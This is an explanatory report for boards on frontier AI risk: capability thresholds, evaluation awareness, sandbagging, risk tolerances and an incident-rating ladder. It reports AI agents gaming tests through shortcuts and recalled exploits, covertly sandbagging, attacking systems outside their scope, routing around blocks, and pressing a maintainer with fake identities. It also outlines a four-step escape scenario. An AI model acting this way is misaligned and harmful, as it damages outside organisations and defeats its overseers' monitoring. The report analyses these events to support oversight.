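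Because it is so hard to rule out that a model belongs in a tier, developers sometimes apply the tier's safeguards before anyone has shown that it does. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to need them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cybersecurity for Astra. On 1 September, after more tests, it said that it believed Astra met the threshold. A director who saw "Critical" in both months would need to know that OpenAI did not reach that conclusion until September.

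### Astra at the Critical cyber level

Most of the published evidence on Astra concerns the first half of OpenAI's definition of Critical, which covers finding and exploiting zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many hardened critical systems.

OpenAI started with automated tests. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort setting, but OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated. In one exercise, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, so it recalled a different one, published in 2024, and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days.

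The most direct evidence came from two supervised attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. The experts could step in for safety and to check results, but not to offer ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra's system card reports that the attack worked on the official version after a further 12 hours. In the other attack, Astra took 12 hours to get from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

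Irregular's results were more mixed. On a set of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra failed all seven challenges in the hardest class. Seven failures are weak evidence of inability, since Astra's success rate on such challenges could still be as high as 35% by the formula above, assuming the challenges are similar.

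The successes matter more than the failures because they show that Astra can do at least some of what the definition describes. How well two targets represent "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's announcement gave no numerical cut-off, so no score could have settled the question. Given this uncertainty, the company chose the stricter tier, which would be a less dangerous mistake than wrongly choosing the lower one.

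### Claude Opus 5.5 between CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. It treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, the same result it had reached for Claude Opus 5 two months earlier. Treating a model as CB-1 means giving it the matching protections, whether or not anyone has shown that a novice could build a weapon with its help.

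The CB-2 half of the finding is negative. An outside review of the same decision for another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, gives an idea of the evidence behind such findings. MCNAIR found that most of the case depended on red-teaming, in which experts and non-experts tried to get useful help from the model. These testers found its strategic judgement, original ideas and technical guidance inadequate. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1.

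Red-teaming can reveal weaknesses that a multiple-choice test would miss, such as a plan that sounds expert but would fail in practice. It is also hard for outsiders to repeat, and its results may depend on who does it and how long they have. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet still placed it below CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. A model can evidently help attackers a great deal and still fall below CB-2, and Anthropic's experts decide how much help is enough to reach it.

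Directors can ask what result would have led to the opposite finding. On a scored test, that result is a number. For red-teaming, management could define it in advance, for instance by stating how many independent experts would have to judge that the model can substitute for a scarce specialist.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, which no ordinary test can detect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside AI companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development.

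Anthropic has placed some models in a tier by comparing them with another model. Because Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation, Anthropic concluded that it did not cross the threshold. This is sensible if Mythos 5 was placed correctly, but an error in that placement would carry over to every model compared with Mythos 5. For Opus 5, whose research skills were comparable to those of Mythos 5, Anthropic added that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers.

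Earlier in the year, Anthropic relied partly on a survey that asked staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. One respondent never directly answered that this was unlikely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that Anthropic's models had already saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, and found that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The review criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and pointed out that AI might speed up research substantially well before it could replace researchers.

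In September 2026 Anthropic published a new measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index applies a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI to Anthropic's internal work records, including Slack messages. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

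In August, Claude led 26% of the work. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Claude's share had risen steeply, from less than 1% in February according to Mint, or from 1% in March according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. They can read far more records than people could, but they may share blind spots with the models that did the work, and changing the rating model could change the index even if the work stayed the same. Anthropic could measure both problems by having people rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, and by re-rating old records whenever it changes the rating model.

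Even a perfectly rated index would not show whether research had doubled in speed. Suppose the shares stand for the time that the work would have taken without AI. If AI cut the time for the 26% to nothing and changed nothing else, research would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Now suppose that AI also speeds up another 64% of the work, the part done in collaboration. If that part goes 1.5 times as fast, the total speed-up is

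1 / (0.64/1.5 + 0.10) ≈ 1.9

and if it goes twice as fast, the total is about 2.4. The same index value fits a company below the threshold and one above it. The real relation is looser still, because research also waits for computing power and for experiments to finish.

The finding on speed therefore remains a judgement. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Readers can compare that statement with the trend in the index. To test the statement properly, Anthropic would need to time similar research projects with and without the newest models.

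### Weak elicitation

A test that fails to bring out what a model can do will place the model in too low a tier. Refusals are the easiest cause to measure. In the table above, Astra's raw score for tacit knowledge is 63.3%, well below the cut-off of 80%. Counting refusals and evasive answers as correct adds the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions and raises the score to 90%. The true figure is probably between the two, since Astra might have got some of those questions wrong if it had tried to answer them.

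Testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained not to refuse, shows directly whether refusals lowered a model's scores. OpenAI did this for the Critical tier in biology. On a test of how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, against a cut-off of 0.60. On a test of which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the scores were 0.42 and 0.45, against a cut-off of 0.75. Refusals clearly did not keep Astra below the cut-offs in these tests. The cut-offs are less certain than the scores, because OpenAI set them through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

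Results also depend on the time, tools and working methods used in testing. If OpenAI's experts had stopped the browser test after a day, they would have recorded a failure. Developers can reduce the risk of underestimating a model by giving it a larger budget and by inviting outside testers with their own methods. They should also report how scores change as the budget grows, because if the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the developer has not found the model's limit.

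Other errors overstate a model's capability. OpenAI retired an older biology test in which a model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one protein was correct every time. Some early versions of Astra inferred this from the name of a setting in the test software, which included "single_true". Reading the transcripts revealed the shortcut, which the scores alone would not have shown.

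### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it notices it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and usually measure it by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for signs that Astra would mislead its users or sabotage their work. According to Astra's system card, the model mentioned being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. Apollo also had only three days for the work.

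More realistic tests help reduce test awareness. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the final step in a simulated workspace. Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, far less than in Apollo's tests, and Sol did so in 2.8%. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol, or 53% fewer for Astra. When OpenAI left out the cases in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra had about 57% fewer, so the cases of open awareness do not explain its better result.

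OpenAI tested how realistic the simulated records were by having another model pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. The model wrongly picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time, where 50% would have meant that it could not tell them apart.

Suspecting that it is in a test does not always make a model behave better. AISI put Astra in a simulated security exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise. It often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and AISI could not yet say whether it would have attacked real projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500 runs.

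Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a capability test, is the worse possibility for the tiers themselves. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI then told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read only the chain of thought flagged fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

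OpenAI had asked for this behaviour, and the experiment is not evidence that Astra held back on the tests that decided its tier. Astra did not try to hide the sandbagging when OpenAI told it only that a monitor was reading its reasoning. But a low score is weaker evidence when a model could hide its ability. This matters most where a developer uses low scores to rule out a capability, as OpenAI did for Critical biology. Such findings need support from other sources, such as further training that rewards the model for high scores, or checks for signs of the same ability in ordinary use.

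### Safety buffers

A safety buffer is a margin below a cut-off. Once a model's score enters the margin, the developer acts as if the model had reached the cut-off. The buffer allows for measurement error, ability that the testers failed to bring out, and progress before the next test.

Suppose an earlier version of Kestrel had scored 52% on its 100 break-in exercises, where the cut-off is 60%. If the exercises are a random sample of the networks that criminals attack, the one-sided 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so a score of 52% does not quite exclude a true rate of 60%. Running the same exercises again would not remove the error that comes from choosing those 100. Suppose also that outside testers with better tools usually raise the score by 5 points, and that updates raise it by 2 points a month, or 6 points over the three months until the next test. The three allowances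 total 19 points, so the developer would start to prepare its safeguards at 41%, which is 19 points below the cut-off.

A buffer this wide would place unnecessary restrictions on the users of some models, because some that score 41% would never have reached 60%. Adding the allowances also assumes that the worst case occurs for all three at once. A developer could narrow the buffer by testing more often or by using more exercises. With 400 exercises instead of 100, the margin of error would halve to about 4 points.

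Readers need to know how far a score is from its cut-off before they can rely on a finding of "below threshold". To test automated research, OpenAI asked Astra to fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments. Astra fixed 78%, which OpenAI judged to be below its cut-off for High. With 41 bugs, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 88%. Sampling error could easily explain the shortfall if the cut-off were 80%, but would be an unlikely explanation if it were 95%.

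## Risk tolerance, indicators and estimates of harm

Kestrel's developer adds safeguards once a model scores 60% on its break-in exercises. To defend that cut-off to a director, management would have to show how much harm a model with that score adds, and why that amount is acceptable. SaferAI, a research organisation for AI risk management, has published a method for doing both and has tried parts of it on cyberattacks.

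### Paired thresholds

The method starts with a risk tolerance, the amount of risk that a company or society has decided to accept. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state it as a probability and a severity over a fixed period, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given loss. When nobody can quantify the severity, they would let developers describe a scenario and give it a numerical probability instead. One example is a 10% limit on the yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

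Nobody can measure yearly losses while a model is in training, so the developer translates the tolerance into thresholds on things it can measure. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a proxy for the level of risk, usually a test score but sometimes an outside signal, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models. A key control indicator (KCI) is a proxy for how well a safeguard works. Each KRI threshold is paired with a KCI threshold that the safeguards must meet or exceed once the model reaches the KRI threshold. In a made-up example from the framework, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises, needs the third of RAND's five grades of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

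A risk model links the two thresholds. It is a step-by-step account of how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, with an estimate for each step. Campos and colleagues concede that developers find it hard to establish such links with current methods.

A developer can use a risk model to work out any one of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold from the other two. In principle, it would set the tolerance, measure the capability and then build whatever safeguards the calculation requires. But according to the framework, developers have few safeguards against the worst harms, so they must treat their existing safeguards as fixed and limit capability instead. A developer that can't reach the required KCI has to pause development until it can.

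### A worked example

Suppose that Kestrel's developer treats its tolerance as a budget, as the framework suggests, and allots $20 million a year to attacks on large companies. Without Kestrel, criminals attempt 100 such attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $50 million. The expected harm is

100 × 0.02 × $50 million = $100 million a year

The developer's analysts think that Kestrel, without safeguards, would raise the number of attacks to 130 and the success rate to 3%:

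130 × 0.03 × $50 million = $195 million a year

Kestrel adds $95 million. To keep the increase to $20 million, safeguards must remove $75 million of it, or about 79%. If criminals who fail to get Kestrel's help attack as they did before, the KCI threshold is that no more than 21% of would-be attackers may get past the safeguards.

The 3% is only a best guess. The table shows what happens if the true rate is between 2.5% and 6%, with everything else unchanged.

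| Success rate with Kestrel | Expected harm per year | Added by Kestrel | Share that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $162.5 million | $62.5 million | 68% |
| 3% | $195 million | $95 million | 79% |
| 4% | $260 million | $160 million | 88% |
| 6% | $390 million | $290 million | 93% |

The same rows could serve as KRI and KCI pairs for four models of rising skill, with stronger safeguards required at each step.

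Kestrel's filter alone lets about 46% of persistent attackers through, so it removes only 54% of the added harm, which is too little in every row. With account closures as well, about 14% get through, so the safeguards remove 86% of the added harm. That is enough at 2.5% and 3%, but falls just short at 4%. At 6%, about $41 million of added harm would remain, twice the tolerance.

The developer can also run the calculation backwards. Safeguards that remove 86% keep the increase under $20 million as long as the true success rate is below about 3.7%. So the developer would set its KRI threshold at the test score where experts expect a success rate of 3.7%, and hold back any model that scores higher.

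### What experts make of a test score

The success rate with Kestrel's help is the hardest of these inputs to obtain. Past attacks give a rough idea of frequency and cost, but there are no records of attacks that used an unreleased model, so SaferAI asked experts for estimates.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, studied the step of a larger attack in which a criminal group, having tricked its way into an S&P 500 company, must create and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five Cybench tasks, which the fastest human teams had solved in 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its language model could solve.

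The experts met online for two hours, in two groups. They spent 15 minutes on each task, making private estimates, discussing them and revising them. This is a variant of the Delphi method in which the organisers average the final answers and do not press for agreement. Of 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers removed answers from two who had misread the question, and the published table has only five experts' figures for the harder tasks.

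The panel put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve Cybench's hardest tasks. The second range is wide mostly because the two groups disagreed. On the fourth task, the final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60% in one group and 33% and 33% in the other. The average of 48% is not close to any of these estimates.

The first group reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited technical skill, so a strong model would help them a great deal. The second thought that few criminals know how to use a model well, and that isolated puzzles are a poor guide to real malware work, where many problems are tangled together. If harm is proportional to the success rate at this step, the first group's view implies about four times as much added harm as the second's.

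Discussion widened the gap between the two groups' average estimates for the fourth task from 18 percentage points to 25. With panels this small, an expert's final answer may depend a good deal on who else was in the group. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

Murray and colleagues argue that more puzzles of this kind would not resolve the disagreement. They prefer uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without AI, as the laboratory trial with novices did for biology.

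### Nine models of cyberattack

SaferAI's next study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), modeled whole attacks. Its nine risk models cover attacks ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt.

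The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the chances of its steps, because the attacker has to complete every one, such as getting in, moving through the network and encrypting the files. If an attack has six steps, and each succeeds 80% of the time once the one before it has, the whole attack succeeds 26% of the time. If AI raises each step to 90%, that figure roughly doubles to 53%. A little help at every step can therefore greatly increase the chance of success, and small errors in the experts' estimates compound in the same way.

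To estimate a baseline without AI, the researchers used threat reports, case studies and other records, mostly from before criminals had adopted AI widely. This evidence is patchy because attackers publish little and victims often don't disclose attacks, and values for the same statistic can differ widely between sources. To estimate what AI changes, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. These experts worked on only one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small firms. The researchers asked each expert for up to 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a plausible range and a level of confidence. The experts revised their figures after a workshop.

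This takes weeks or months, so for the other eight risk models the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to simulate five fictional experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, lists four tests of these simulated experts. The tests check whether they can judge how hard a task is, whether they predict that AI that solves harder tasks will help attackers more, whether their estimates move in the right direction when the attacker or the defences change, and whether their trends resemble those of human panels. None of the tests compares their estimates with losses from real attacks.

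The researchers combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution of possible yearly losses.

With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. They fell below it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers offer two reasons for the fall. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. The experts' ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, which excluded some of the rare large losses and lowered the average, so at least part of the fall comes from the method.

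Both human and simulated experts estimated the risk to small firms, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When two factors are multiplied and each is 70% lower, the product is about one-eleventh as large. In the full risk model, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one. A minority of very high values raised the humans' average so much that it fell outside the middle half of their distribution. No outside data show which panel was closer to the truth.

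The risk models also leave out safeguards, because they assume that attackers have full access to the AI. They can link a KRI to harm, but they include no KCI. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the harm estimates by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, much as in the Kestrel example. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but consider the figures useful for ranking risks. The figures are a year old, and Astra has since broken into a real browser and a hardened operating system, so the higher estimates for AI that solves every benchmark task are probably more relevant now.

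Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to use "state of the art" risk modelling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, says that the code does not define the phrase and that there is no consensus on what it means.

### Should a tolerance have a number?

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that companies should define risk thresholds, which are limits on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. They reason that a company that releases a model accepts some risk whether or not it says so. It should therefore state how much risk it will accept before it sees the estimate, when it is less tempted to find the result acceptable. This seems right, but a fixed limit creates a temptation to lower the estimate instead. With Kestrel, an analyst under pressure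 need only write 3.5% instead of 4% for the safeguards to pass. Koessler and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest using outside assessors, or asking different people about different steps so that no one person can steer the total.

A threshold is useful only if the estimates are also accurate enough to affect the decision, though their range can still be wide. In every row of the Kestrel table, safeguards that remove 60% of the added harm fail and those that remove 95% pass, so the developer can judge either without knowing the exact success rate. But SaferAI's human and simulated panels differed by far more than the rows of that table. If Kestrel's added harm could be anything from $29 million to $290 million, the share that safeguards must remove would range from 31% to 93%, and management could defend almost any safeguard.

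Supporters of numerical thresholds also want to compare cyber and biological risks on one scale, such as deaths or dollars, which they cannot do with capability thresholds. But nobody has the data to place loss of control on that scale.

Analysts can estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Jackson and colleagues point to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which split a reactor disaster into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them. An analyst could try this with loss of control by splitting it into four steps: a model tries to escape its controls, monitoring misses the attempt, a copy reaches an outside server, and nobody can shut the copy down. If each step had a 10% chance and the steps were independent, the chance of the disaster would be 1 in 10,000. But a model that can manage one step may be able to manage all of them, in which case the chance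 would be closer to 1 in 10. No operating record shows which assumption is better. Jackson and colleagues add that the classical method is a poor fit for language models in open-ended use because it requires engineers to specify in advance how a system can fail.

Numbers also let experts see exactly where they disagree, as the malware panel did. But a report may give the board a single number without mentioning the disagreement. A board paper that gave the panel's view as 48% would have looked precise, even though nobody on the panel held that view.

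Even a correct average can mislead readers about extreme losses. Suppose that 99 in every 100 successful attacks on large companies cost $5 million and the other costs $4.5 billion. The average is still about $50 million, so none of the earlier results change. Losses in a typical year with an unsafeguarded Kestrel would now be about $20 million, but the yearly chance of at least one $4.5 billion loss would rise from 2% to nearly 4%. Murray and colleagues say that experts find it hard to judge such extremes by intuition, and that decision-makers may prefer to see the probability of exceeding a given loss.

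Both Campos and colleagues and Koessler and colleagues think that regulators have the best claim to set the limit. A regulator could copy a limit from another industry, but these vary enormously. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The highest acceptable frequency ranges from one in a million a year, for the transport of dangerous substances in the UK, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

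The alternative is to weigh the harms against the benefits, which few regulators appear to have done systematically. Maritime regulators did, using aviation figures in which company revenue was a proxy for the benefit to society. For AI, revenue would miss much of the value of scientific advances.

Until regulators set limits, companies have to choose their own, and the risks those limits allow add up. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems. If six developers each allowed $20 million a year in added harm, the total could reach $120 million a year.

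Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. SaferAI's later results support their caution about letting risk thresholds determine decisions. For cyberattacks, the most useful figure for a board may be a break-even value such as Kestrel's 3.7%, because directors can ask how many of the experts believe the true rate is higher.

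### What developers' frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by SaferAI staff first published in December 2025, compares twelve developers' safety frameworks with the approach of Campos and colleagues. On the part covering risk tolerance, KRIs and KCIs, scores ranged from 5% for Cohere to 28% for OpenAI, with a median of 17%. A company that combined the best provisions of all twelve would have scored 39% on this part, its lowest score on any part of the assessment.

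| What a framework should contain | Scores |
|---|---|
| Risk tolerance described in words | Meta 75%; OpenAI and xAI at least 50%; four companies below 25% |
| Risk tolerance as probability times severity | None above 10% |
| KRI thresholds in words | Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI highest at 50% |
| KRI thresholds in numbers | Eight companies at 10% or below |
| Security KCIs in words | G42 90%; Google DeepMind and Meta 75%; OpenAI 10% |
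| KCIs for safeguards against misuse, in words | OpenAI 75%; Anthropic 50%; Meta 10% |
| KCIs for safeguards against misuse, in numbers | None above 10% |
| Reasons to think that each KRI and KCI pair keeps risk within tolerance | Google DeepMind 50%; Meta and OpenAI 25%; six companies at 10% or below |
| Commitment to halt if safeguards fall short | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI 50%; most others 25% or below |

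SaferAI wrote the framework that supplied the criteria, so a low score may partly reflect a developer's disagreement with SaferAI's method. A company that shared Koessler and colleagues' doubts about risk estimates could reasonably leave out a numerical tolerance and would lose marks for it. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which received the highest mark for security KCIs. The raters judged only what developers promise in their frameworks, so a developer with good unpublished controls could score badly.

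Some of the scores are out of date. A revised version of the assessment mentions Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 but still scores the May 2025 policy, so Anthropic's scores are a poor guide to its current policy.

Several companies describe the harm they want to prevent without giving the probability they would accept. xAI wants to prevent misuse that causes more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. A reader can't tell from this whether xAI would release a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. Google DeepMind describes its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and attaches no acceptance criteria to them.

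The Kestrel example depends on a numerical KCI for misuse, and no framework has a usable one. The raters give as an example a rule that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its safeguards) may succeed. Without such a figure, a director can learn that a filter exists but not how well it must work before the company will release the model.

The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed them to judge their safeguards against those of competitors. Under the version that the raters scored, Anthropic might have lowered its own requirements if another developer had already released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then have been small. A tolerance set this way depends on the least careful developer at the frontier, and it makes the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum describes more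 likely.

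## Counting incidents and near misses

A record of past incidents lets a board check forecasts such as Kestrel's. If analysts expect 40 extra attacks in a year but investigators trace 200 to the model, the forecast was too low. The number of recorded frontier AI incidents grew quickly in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into several organisations' systems during training and tests.

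An incident is an event in which a model, or someone using it, causes harm or gets into a system without permission. Regulators have their own legal definitions. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A control failure occurs when a safeguard doesn't work as intended, whether or not harm follows.

Suppose Kestrel's filter stops working for six hours. That is a control failure even if nobody sends a harmful request. If a criminal uses the gap to write ransomware and a dental practice's antivirus software blocks it, that is a near miss. If the ransomware locks the practice's files, it is an incident. The filter failed in the same way in all three cases, but a board that counts only incidents would not hear about it unless the antivirus software failed too.

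Incident counts are lagging indicators because they record harm that has already happened. Leading indicators are signals that come before harm. A near miss can be both, because it shows that a safeguard such as a filter has failed and may be an early sign of a serious incident.

### The four tiers used in oil and chemicals

Refineries and chemical plants have a standard way to count incidents and near misses. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the United Steelworkers union develop one together. Before that, according to API, some companies had their own metrics, but definitions varied. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an engineering body, published common definitions in 2007, which it describes as the basis for the standard API released in 2010. Slides by Keim, who presented the standard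 for API, show that the unions had left the drafting committee by then.

The current edition of API's *Recommended Practice 754*, from 2021, sorts events and indicators into four tiers. Tier 1 covers the more serious releases of material from tanks, pipes and other equipment, and Tier 2 the less serious ones. Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, such as an emergency valve having to open to prevent a release. Tier 4 covers lapses in operating discipline and management, such as overdue inspections. API defines Tiers 1 and 2 for the whole industry so that the public can compare companies. Each company defines its own indicators for Tiers 3 and 4 and uses them internally.

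The lower tiers can warn of the upper ones because a serious release usually needs several protections to fail together, and each fails alone far more often. Suppose the level in a tank gets too high 50 times a year and the automatic shut-off fails once in 1,000 times. The plant should expect a spill about once in 20 years. If operators grow careless and the level gets too high 100 times a year, it should expect one about every 10 years. The company could wait a decade for the change to show in its spill count, but it would see the rise from 50 to 100 within a year. For this reason, AIChE's *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* treats a rise in minor events as a possible sign that a serious one is imminent.

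Minor events can warn of serious ones only if they share causes. In testimony to the Chemical Safety Board, Keim cited the Baker panel, which examined BP's US refineries after an explosion at one of them killed 15 people in 2005. The panel had pointed out that an excellent personal injury record is not evidence of process safety. A refinery can prevent slips and falls while its tanks corrode. The CCPS training workshop *Process Safety Metrics* therefore teaches companies to test whether their Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators have any "leading value".

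### A ladder for frontier AI

An equivalent ladder for frontier AI needs a counterpart to the tank. The best candidate is the model's authorised scope, meaning the systems, data and people it has permission to deal with. An action by the model on a system outside that scope then corresponds to a chemical leak.

| Rung | Oil and chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More serious release | Deaths or injuries, large losses, or control of an outside organisation's live systems |
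| 2 | Less serious release | Unauthorised access to outside systems or data, with limited harm |
| 3 | Challenge to a safety system | An attempt that a safeguard or a person stops, or an escape that stays inside the developer's network |
| 4 | Lapse in discipline or management | Monitoring left off, alerts left unanswered, or test tasks that nobody has shown to be solvable |

Rung 1 is the worst here, while in OpenAI's governance framework the highest-numbered tier is the worst.

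The last entry in the table comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), about the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised without permission. Agents that could not solve a task by permitted means looked for other ways to solve it. A developer can easily count unsolved tasks before a test starts, so the count is a candidate for a leading indicator.

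The analogy with refineries is flawed in several ways. A refinery changes slowly, so the ratio of minor to major events stays fairly steady. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a more capable model may succeed where its predecessor was stopped. The number of near misses could then fall because more attempts had become breaches.

Unlike leaking gas, an AI agent can also look for a way around a barrier. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an agent that broke into a government health portal met blocks and found a way around them (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). Agents can help each other too, so one failure makes the next more likely. And some of the worst dangers, such as a biological attack, may occur without any less serious incidents first.

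### Where the events of 2026 fall

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. The breach is on rung 1, the top rung of the ladder, because the agents controlled live systems. It would be on rung 2 if the top rung were reserved for casualties or large losses.

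Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package made by one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. These breaches belong on at least rung 2. The number of systems is not enough to determine the exact rating, because 15 hospital servers would call for a different rating from 15 test laptops.

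The Australian case is on rung 2. An OpenAI agent researching public medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The portal held aggregated figures rather than individual claims or medical histories, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

The UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a closer call, in which agents in a July test tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, so the main attempt belongs on rung 3 when judged by its outcome.

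These ratings use actual harm. To rate potential harm, an assessor can ask what would have happened if the last protection that worked had failed.

| Event | Rung by actual harm | Rung by potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic's three organisations | 2 or higher | Depends on the systems reached |
| Medicare portal | 2 | 2 if the portal was isolated, 1 if it led to sensitive systems |
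| AISI's test | 3 | 1 |

In AISI's case, the code could have reached everyone who used the project if the maintainer had approved it. AISI wrote that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

Actual harm is easier to establish than potential harm, but it depends partly on luck, so potential harm is a better guide to what needs fixing. However, an assessor who imagines enough further failures can rate almost any intrusion as catastrophic. The limit of one extra failure restricts this kind of exaggeration. A report can give both ratings, and the cases where they differ deserve the most discussion.

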